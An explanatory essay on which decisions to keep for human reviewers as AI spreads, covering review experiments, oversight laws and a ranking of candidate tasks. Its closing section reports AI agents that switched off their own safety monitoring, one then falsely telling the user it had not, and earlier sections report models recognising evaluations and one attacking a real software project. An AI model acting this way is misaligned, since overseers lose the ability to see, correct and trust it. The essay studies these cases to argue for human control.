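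In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they made a guess, discussed it with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model's answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting all the model's answers.

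These figures imply that people corrected some of the model's errors, giving the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where its original answer was wrong. But they failed to give the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from its responses.

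Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not clearly higher (73 percent versus 69 percent). Reading opposing arguments may therefore help a reviewer who mainly needs to catch errors, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. Those with the list got 73 percent right and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone again scored 75 percent. Experts judged only about 40 percent of the suggestions on the list useful.

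People became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people trusted the AI's conclusion more each time they confirmed one of its claims. Later participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but the effect remained.

Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI's answer and also got 73 percent right. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had the AI's answer, and two others scored below 60 percent. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered the best researchers' scores, but a company could test this cheaply by hiding the AI's answer from some of its reviewers.

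In an earlier, more encouraging study from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people had probably helped by answering the questions they already knew. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. When the AI was better at the task than the people, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the two together typically did better than either alone.

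The experiments used models that are now old, and none of the participants was chosen for expertise in the subjects, so the results are weak evidence about a fraud investigator with ten years' experience. They are better evidence that when people lack knowledge of their own, more time, a list of questions and a bonus don't make up for it. A person should therefore settle a referred case only if she knows something the AI doesn't, or can find it out. The accounts employee, for example, can ring the warehouse and ask whether the goods arrived.

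### Can a company trust how its AI reviewer behaves in tests?

Companies choose an AI reviewer by testing it, which works only if the reviewer behaves the same way afterwards. They also rely on being able to see what their AI systems are doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

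One of these is how much of its reasoning an AI writes down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. A human or AI reviewer who reads another system's working may therefore see less of how it reached a decision.

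AISI also found that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more direct measure from Anthropic, which looked for signs of this awareness inside the model. The awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent in three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

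One of AISI's tests led Claude Mythos 5 to attack a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour like this as important evidence of a failure, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested.

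AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign of the trends reversing on their own. For an AI that reviews payments, the safest evidence comes from real cases whose outcome the company learns later. A simple fraud classifier that cannot reason about its situation also avoids much of the problem.

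### Proofs that a computer can check

For some work, people don't have to trust an AI reviewer. Formal verification means writing a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must never do, and then proving mathematically that the program meets it. A proof checker, a small and carefully tested program, goes through every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense while looking for the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker will also reject a proof with a gap that two AI systems missed because they share a blind spot.

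Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs covered the compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, so they also accounted for any errors in translating the program into those instructions.

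*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the project automatically turned existing tests into specifications. These tests feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that the test programs could not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for anyone to review by hand. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

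Someone still has to judge what those lines prove, even if nobody has to read them. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Suppose the accounts department specifies that its software may release a payment only if the invoice matches an order. A program could meet that specification and still pay the same invoice twice, or pay for goods that never arrived. The department could add a rule against paying an invoice twice, and an AI could prove that the program follows it, but the AI could not prove that a delivery note is genuine.

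Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which of its properties have been proved. The proof needs no outside review, but the definitions and the mathematical model of the machine do, and a mistake in either can make the proof worthless. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the software company Succinct reports no attempt by Claude to cheat, but it found that mistakes in the definitions had weakened what some theorems proved. Succinct recommends that people write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to AI.

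How much this helps depends on whether anyone can write down what correct work is.

| Work | What a proof can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended |
| Software with a written standard | The program follows the standard | Whether the standard is right |
| Releasing payments | The software follows the company's rules | Whether the rules are good and the records true |
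| Designing a screen for customers | A few properties, such as that every button works | Whether customers can use it |
| Choosing whom to hire | The software applied the stated criteria | Whether those criteria pick good employees |

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI doing the checking and leaving people the final word. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the statement people need to understand fits in one sentence.

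The programming language Python is harder because it has no precise written definition. In practice, it is defined by what its main program, CPython, does. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents rewrote CPython's functions in a language for proofs and tested each version against the real program. A second agent then had to accept the work. The agents have finished 16 percent of CPython, and the project has produced 418 bug reports. The second agent could miss the same mistakes as the first, but the comparison with the real program doesn't depend on either agent's judgement.

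### What is left for people

Someone still has to choose the goals, because better predictions don't settle how to weigh one goal against another. An AI can calculate that stopping one more fraud will delay 40 good payments, but whether that is worth it depends on what the company owes its suppliers and owners.

People also have to judge specifications and rules, which takes more skill than releasing payments. For example, a reviewer has to anticipate that someone might submit the same invoice twice, and people who have never handled invoices may not think of that.

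Auditing the AI reviewer stays manageable as the business grows. If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen payments and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all payments is wrong. The sample is the same size whether the company makes 60,000 payments or 60 million. At six minutes per payment, the audit takes 300 hours. If the experts catch only half of the errors in the payments they check, they need to check 6,000 payments to reach the same confidence.

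Random samples are poor at finding rare frauds, though. In the earlier example, the AI let through seven frauds among almost 60,000 payments, and a sample of 3,000 would most likely contain none of them. The auditors would also need seeded errors and a record of every fraud that suppliers or the police later reported.

Settling the cases an AI refers is the job most like the original checkpoint, but also the easiest for a company to make meaningless. If a law requires only that a person decide whatever the AI refers, a company can comply by setting the AI to refer almost nothing. The person then decides a handful of payments and has no influence over the rest. To prevent this, someone other than the company would have to set the referral threshold or require the company to send people a fixed number of randomly chosen cases.

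## Which tasks does the law already reserve for people?

Some laws already prevent companies from choosing whether to keep a person involved. These laws cover decisions about individuals, refusals to pay for medical care, flying airliners and the use of nuclear weapons. Some specify what the person must do, while others require only that a person be present.

### Automated decisions about individuals

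Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

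Because of the word "solely", a bank could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "refuse" whenever the software recommends it, and then claim that a human decided. The EU's data protection authorities try to prevent this in their guidance, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

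The Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court of Justice relied on a German court's account that banks refused loans to applicants with poor scores "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could have lost their right to learn the logic behind the decision.

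The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who nearly always agrees with the software. How often people follow a score is evidence of who decides, but it doesn't show how well they check. Good software rarely needs correcting, so a court that looked only at that rate could treat a careful office's decisions as automated. The office would need other evidence, such as records of what its staff examined.

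National data protection authorities enforce Article 22 and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue. In 2023, an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. So courts sometimes examine whether a recorded review was meaningful, but usually only after somebody has been harmed and found the means to sue. A few successful cases also can't show how many companies have improved their reviews.

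Article 22 may also become weaker. Mondaq describes a European Commission proposal to let companies automate a decision that a contract requires, even if a human could make it. The Council of the EU's May 2026 working draft, *Digital Omnibus*, appears to keep that idea. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed on their position in October, but the European Parliament still had to agree on its own before negotiations could begin. The present article applies until the two sides pass a new law.

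### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates how companies build and supervise AI systems. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

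These requirements resemble the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues propose, especially the power to intervene and the knowledge to do so. But neither article requires a person to decide each case. The AI Act would allow a university to let software reject applicants automatically while a competent employee supervises the system and can step in, though Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit those rejections.

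The AI Act reserves one decision for people. If software identifies someone at a distance, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This could prevent a wrongful arrest like the one in Detroit. However, EU or national law can waive the double check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes could lead to someone being wrongly detained.

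None of these oversight rules applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which, according to National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

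The rules will not cover a system already in use on those dates unless its design later changes significantly. A system meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design stays the same. A private company therefore has a reason to introduce a system before the deadline and leave its design alone. Few companies may want to keep an old design for long because AI is improving so fast, but a bank might keep a simple credit-scoring program that works well enough.

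The amendment also relaxed a broader duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, which a company could do by offering a course, even if its staff learned little.

National authorities will enforce the oversight rules, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most large companies. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the required person is or how to enforce the requirement. This is slightly overstated, since Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do and the amending regulation requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors the overseer must catch.

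McClune also describes how a human check can disappear without the employer knowing. OpenAI pays contractors to grade its models' answers, and 404 Media reported in September 2026 that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. An inspector who only confirmed that a person had submitted each grade would not have detected this.

The accounts employee's job would probably fall outside both laws. Paying a supplier's invoice is usually not a decision about an individual, and the AI Act does not list it among high-risk uses. If her company wants a person to approve payments, it has to make that rule itself.

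### Refusals to pay for medical care

Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has allowed only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary when an insurer uses software to review claims. They must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

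The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its system isn't an algorithm. It also covers reviews after treatment. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the patients' files would therefore break it, even though a licensed doctor had nominally made every decision.

Other states have passed similar laws, but small differences in wording change what a company has to do.

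| State | In force since | Rule for denials based on medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | A competent, licensed professional decides after considering the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, even in part |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | An AI algorithm may not be the sole basis for the decision |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent medical judgement |

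Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy nominally, because an insurer could point to a doctor's brief agreement as a second basis for the denial. Arizona's rule is harder to evade, since the medical director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. But the insurer normally employs the medical director and can reward quick decisions.

State insurance regulators enforce these laws. In California, the Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance share the job, and both can inspect an insurer's software and records. They can compare the time a doctor spent on a case with the length of the file, or check whether the doctor opened it. But most Americans with employer health insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

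There is little evidence yet on whether these laws make denials more accurate. One possible measure comes from California's independent medical review, in which outside doctors reconsider a denial. About seven in ten patients who ask the Department of Managed Health Care for a review end up receiving the treatment. That share should fall if insurers' own doctors become more careful, but it could also fall if more people with weak cases apply. To distinguish the two, the regulator would need to re-examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

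### Two pilots in the cockpit

US and EU rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. Aviation authorities enforce this through the licences that airlines need to operate. Compliance is easy to check because the pilots are either on board or not.

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, so that airlines could use smaller crews on long flights. In 2025, a study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show that this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying alone might fall ill or fall asleep, would have nobody to cross-check decisions and could not easily leave to use the toilet. In an emergency, the resting pilot might still be groggy. The study concerned today's cockpits, and one designed for a single pilot might perform better.

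Other evidence for the second pilot is less clear. In simulator tests that NASA published in 2017, pilots flying alone reported a much heavier workload and rated their flights less safe than two-pilot crews did, but the solo pilots overcame every failure the researchers simulated.

In February 2024, the first officer of a Lufthansa plane flying from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was using the toilet. The autopilot kept the plane flying for about ten minutes until the captain returned to the cockpit. The case is hard to interpret because it shows both the danger of leaving one pilot alone and how well the automation worked during a calm part of the flight.

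As with the federal rule on train crews, the outcome depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Those who want to remove the second pilot have to show that flights would be just as safe, which is difficult when airline accidents are already so rare. EASA did not need evidence that second pilots prevent a certain number of accidents. This arrangement can preserve a useful check whose benefit cannot yet be measured statistically, as well as one that is no longer useful.

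Unlike most of the checkers described so far, the second pilot does more than monitor the automation. She is also there to catch the other pilot's errors and to take over if he collapses. Better software could replace her as a monitor well before it could land the plane on its own.

### Decisions to use force

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time the two countries had jointly said so. Their statements created no legal duty and gave neither government a way to inspect the other's command system. The presidents also did not explain how much control a human needs, so a leader who had two minutes to accept a computer's recommendation would satisfy the wording.

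The US Congress included a related policy in its defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement concerns the decision itself, whereas the statute concerns the officers who carry it out. These officers could still refuse an order, as soldiers have done before, although the statute doesn't require them to judge whether the order is right. It also sets no penalty for ignoring the policy, so enforcement depends mainly on the armed forces' procedures and Congress's control of their budget.

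Neither text would clearly protect the role Stanislav Petrov played in 1983, that of judging whether a missile warning was genuine. A government could automate that judgement and still leave the final decision to a human leader, who would then depend on the machine's assessment. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States made a broader commitment to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. The broader wording is better if a government wants to keep the chance that somebody will recognise a false alarm.

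There is even less agreement on other weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva had agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. An earlier working text from the same talks called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves each army a lot of room to decide how much control a situation requires.

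These texts matter more as standards for criticising a government than as enforceable law. They may also influence how armed forces design their systems, but the details of nuclear command are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the commitments have changed anything.

### Why some financial regulators prefer accountability

Financial regulators have begun to doubt that a person can usefully check each output of an AI system. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, consider it more important to retain overall accountability. Someone would then answer for the whole process, whether or not a person had approved each decision.

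Banks and insurers raised similar doubts at three meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025. According to the Bank of England's summary (2026), participants thought the spread of AI agents challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring whole systems and on limiting what they can do. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the consortium, which the Bank convenes, also thought a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained". These were the participants' views, not the Bank's, and companies that could save wages by removing checks have a financial reason to doubt their value.

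The experiments on human checkers, especially Anthropic's, still give them some support. An executive who must answer for fraud losses has a reason to test the payment software with seeded errors and to buy a better system if it fails. British law already makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a bank's business, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is working on less binding guidance. Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026) reports that the board asked for comments in June on 12 proposed "sound practices" for senior managers.

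Accountability for the whole process is an imperfect substitute for a checkpoint because it usually takes effect after the damage. It therefore suits thousands of small payments better than a single transfer that could ruin the bank. Like liability, it also does nothing to preserve employees' leverage.

### What the rules ask of a person

A rule is harder to satisfy with a signature alone if it names a decision, requires a qualified person to make that decision and obliges them to examine the case. Existing rules differ considerably on all three points.

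| Rule | Decision named | Qualified person | Duty to examine the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with serious effects on an individual | Only in guidance | Only in guidance |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None in general | Yes | No, but the person must be able to understand and override the system |
| AI Act, identification at a distance | Acting on a match | Two competent people | Yes, each verifies the match separately |
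| California's SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | Yes, including the patient's history |
| Two-pilot rule | None | Two licensed pilots | No single case to examine |
| US–China statements | Using nuclear weapons | Any human | No |
| US nuclear policy | Carrying out the president's decision | Any human | No |

The most detailed rules cover decisions that leave a record. A regulator can reopen a denied claim or a mistaken match and ask what the reviewer looked at. The nuclear commitments protect against far greater harm, but they require little more than that a human be present or act, and no outside inspector can check even that.

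The wording of a single rule may not show everything the law requires. The two-pilot rule appears to require only that two people be present, but other rules make airline pilots prove their skills regularly, usually in a simulator where they have to handle failures. SB 1120 requires the doctors who review insurance claims to consider the patient's history, but it doesn't require a similar test of how many wrong denials they would catch.

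## Which tasks are the strongest candidates?

Lawmakers have reserved tasks for people one at a time and for different reasons, so existing law is a poor guide to where a human check would do the most good. The evidence on cost, attention and power supports five tests for choosing tasks more deliberately, though no single author proposes all five together.

1. The decision is rare relative to output. If a person has to act on every unit of output, either the cost of the reserved task grows with the economy or people check less, as the code reviewers did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

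2. A mistake is hard to reverse. Auditors can find and correct many errors by sampling finished work, which takes far less time than stopping every case. Stopping a case in advance is worthwhile mainly when a correction would come too late, as with a transfer that could ruin a bank.

3. A person can judge the decision from information that the AI did not supply. Recchia and colleagues found that people who researched a question with an AI's answer in front of them did no better than the AI alone.

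4. Withholding consent really stops the process. Northern Ireland's power workers could do this, but the Chinese general who refused to march on Tiananmen Square could not.

5. Delay is affordable. Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to doubt the missile warning, while Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

A simple formula shows how the tests fit together:

value of checking one decision = p × q × s × h − (review cost + delay cost)

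Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, q is the chance that the reviewer recognises the error, s is the chance that her objection stops it, and h is the harm that nobody could undo later. The first test concerns how often the company pays for a review, the second concerns h, the third q, the fourth s, and the fifth the losses from delay. If q or s is zero, the check is worth nothing, however great the harm. Otherwise, even an expensive review can be worthwhile if h is large enough.

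Suppose an employee catches half of all fraudulent payments and can always stop the ones she catches. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and the company can't recover the money, reviewing a $500 payment saves 25 cents on average, which is less than the cost of six minutes of her time. Reviewing a $50 million transfer saves $25,000 on average. If that review costs $2,000 in wages and delay, it is worthwhile as long as at least about one such transfer in 12,500 is fraudulent.

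The formula leaves out leverage, such as an official's power to refuse an illegal order. That power is valuable even if the software never makes a mistake, and it depends mostly on the fourth test.

### Ten candidates

The ratings below are judgements about typical cases, and a different design of the work would change several of them.

| Candidate | Rare | Hard to reverse | Independent information | Refusal stops it | Delay affordable | Case for reserving it |
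|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action of a software agent | No | Rarely | Partly | Yes | No | Weak |
| Merging code | No | Sometimes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Weak, except for critical code |
| Reading medical scans | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Usually | Depends on whether people add accuracy |
| Denying a benefit or claim | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if payments continue | Fairly strong |
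| Releasing large payments or transferring ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Using lethal force | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Strong for planned attacks |
| Launching nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Strong |
| Final court judgments | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Usually | Strong |
| Appointing officials and changing laws | Yes | Partly | Yes | Usually | Yes | Strong |
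| Training, deploying or loosening the monitoring of AI systems | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Disputed | Strong, but current checks are weak |

### Software agents, code and scans

A software agent may take hundreds of small steps in an hour. The user can undo most of them, and people rarely catch the dangerous ones. Since 14 August, Anthropic's programming agent no longer asks for permission at every step by default, according to the newsletter AI For Humans. It makes more sense to have a person approve only the few irreversible actions, such as deleting a database with no backup.

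Developers can usually reverse a merged change within minutes, and human review of every change is already slow. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software companies in which agents significantly increased how much code developers produced, but not how much software the companies shipped.

Reversing a change doesn't always reverse its effects, though. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and people had to repair many of them by hand. A human reviewer might have missed the fault. Sending the update to a few thousand computers first would have limited the damage without relying on anyone's attention. Reserving the merge for a person is more useful against malicious code, such as a change that quietly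 steals passwords, because a gradual release may not reveal it.

It is harder to decide whether medical scans belong on the list. A radiologist can judge the image directly, and the harm from a missed cancer may be irreversible. But there are a great many scans, and a radiologist who overlooks a cancer doesn't prevent any harm. The MASAI trial supports keeping radiologists involved. If a later trial found that AI alone missed fewer cancers, a law that still required a human reading could harm patients.

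A hospital could instead reserve the decision to operate for a surgeon. Few screened women have cancer, so there would be far fewer of these decisions than scans to read. The surgeon would also have the results of a biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a piece of tissue. This check would protect women from unnecessary surgery, but not from cancers the AI missed, because those cases would never reach the surgeon.

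### Claims and large payments

A health insurer needs a person to review a claim only before refusing it. Software can approve claims at once, and several American states already restrict automated denials. If software approves nine claims in ten, doctors have a tenth as many to review. Some automatic approvals will be mistakes, but the insurer bears their cost and so has a strong incentive to look for them. Delay is acceptable only if it doesn't harm the patient, so an existing benefit should continue until a person has decided. The case for reviewing only refusals would be weaker in a programme with widespread fraud, where paying first might cost too much.

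Large payments pass all five tests, and a theft from Bangladesh's central bank illustrates most of them. In February 2016, hackers used the bank's own credentials to send 35 payment orders, worth almost $1 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed held back 30, but the other five, worth $101 million, went through. One of the five, for $20 million, failed after another bank queried the misspelling of "foundation" as "fandation". Most of the remaining $81 million disappeared through casinos in the Philippines.

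The New York Fed had sent questions to Dhaka, but it was the weekend there. If the Fed had held every order until an official in Dhaka confirmed it by telephone, all 35 would have failed, because the call would not have relied on the payment system that the hackers had entered. But if a rule requires calls only for large payments, thieves can avoid it by splitting them. A $50 million theft could become 5,000 payments of $10,000, so the rule also has to limit the total that one recipient or group of new recipients can receive.

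Transfers of ownership have similar advantages. House sales usually take weeks anyway, and a registrar can contact the present owner. Company transfers also matter for leverage, because owners choose the directors, who decide how much of the company's work to hand to AI.

### Lethal force and nuclear weapons

A planned attack usually leaves time for a person to examine the target. A large military could staff this check even at the rate Newsweek reported in Iran, more than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours, if it considered the check important enough. If two officers spent four hours on each target, 1,000 targets a day would require 1,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. They would also need recent images or reports from people on the ground, because spending four hours reading an outdated file would not help.

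In defence against incoming missiles, deciding when and where to switch on a weapon's automatic mode is a more useful human check than deciding whether to stop each shot. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the border between Kuwait and Iraq mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing its crew of two. The soldiers could refuse to fire, but they had too little time and information to use that authority well. They had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace.

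Nuclear launch passes the tests of rarity and irreversibility more clearly than any other candidate. The information test is harder to pass. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack after a training scenario got into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no missiles. An AI that combined all the sensor data into one assessment might be more accurate on average, but officers couldn't check it this way unless they could still see the separate readings.

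How long a leader can wait depends partly on the country's weapons. Land-based missiles are vulnerable, so a leader who plans to launch them before an attack lands may have only minutes to decide. Leaders whose submarines would survive an attack can choose to wait until they are sure it is real. The rarity of this decision also has a drawback, because nobody learns to make it through practice. Realistic exercises with false alarms can help, as long as the exercise data is kept out of the live system.

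### Courts and governments

Judges can hear witnesses and question both sides, so they don't have to rely on an AI's summary. If Restrepo is right, keeping human judges would probably not hold back growth. Their leverage comes instead from their power to refuse a conviction, which a government needs if it wants to jail an opponent lawfully. The refusal works only if the police and prisons obey it.

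Courts also handle many routine cases, such as debts that the borrower doesn't contest. A judge who had to sign hundreds of those orders a day might stop checking them, like the employees who signed foreclosure affidavits. Software could issue undisputed orders for small sums, as long as anyone affected could easily reopen the case. A judge would still have to decide disputed cases and approve any judgment that takes away a person's home or freedom. Delay does harm here too, especially to defendants who wait in jail.

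Appointments and new laws are rare compared with the decisions that follow from them. A parliament can repeal most laws, but not one that removes its power to do so. A law that postpones elections or puts the army under automated command could be permanent in practice, so the case for requiring human consent is stronger for such laws than for a change in the petrol tax.

Legislators can also approve things they haven't read. In December 2020, both houses of the US Congress passed a 5,593-page spending bill within hours of receiving its text. AI could make that more common by drafting rules faster than anyone can study them. A minimum reading period based on a bill's length and a limit on how many regulations a minister can issue at once would both help. When making appointments, a minister might sign whatever list the software produces. Interviewing the candidates would give the minister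 some independent information.

### Training, deploying and monitoring AI

Decisions about AI systems affect all the other candidates. A faulty payment program endangers one company, but a fault in a widely used model could affect payments, code reviews and summaries of evidence for judges at the same time. The last row of the table covers decisions to start a large training run, deploy the finished model, and loosen the systems that monitor it.

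Companies start few very large training runs, and each one costs so much that a week of review would add little to the expense. Reviewers can't inspect a model before it is trained, so they have to rely on predictions based on smaller models. But they can check for themselves whether the company has secured its computers and dealt with the problems it found in the previous model.

Reviewers can test the finished model before deployment, although models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is much harder to reverse than offering the same model as an online service, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall weights that anyone can download. A company also needs to decide whether to use a new model internally, because the model can damage the company's systems before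 any customer sees it.

#### When agents loosened their own monitoring

The case for reserving decisions about monitoring for people grew stronger in October 2026, when OpenAI described two agents that had weakened monitoring without anyone's consent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. The agent had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat app, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts.

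OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent moving a program to a new setting disconnected it from its monitor to make the code match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

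OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks, but says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The cause matters for how OpenAI trains the next model, but an alert that never reaches the security team is equally useless whether the agents were over-persistent or tend to evade monitoring. A few cases can't show how often agents do this.

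Both agents could change the monitoring without a person's approval, so nobody could refuse. In the second case, the agent gave the user false information about the monitor. A reservation would have to take the ability to change monitoring away from agents and give it to a person outside the project, who would see exactly which monitor was about to stop.

Such a check need not take much time. Suppose a laboratory makes 100,000 code changes a month, of which 200 affect monitoring. Reviewing each of those 200 for half an hour would take 100 hours, less than one engineer's working month, whereas reviewing every change for that long would take more than 300 engineers.

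Finding the 200 is harder. A rule that protects the monitor's own files might have missed the second case, where the agent seems to have changed the program rather than the monitor. A safer system would block any program that isn't connected to its monitor and sound an alarm whenever a monitor stopped reporting. A person would have to approve any exception.

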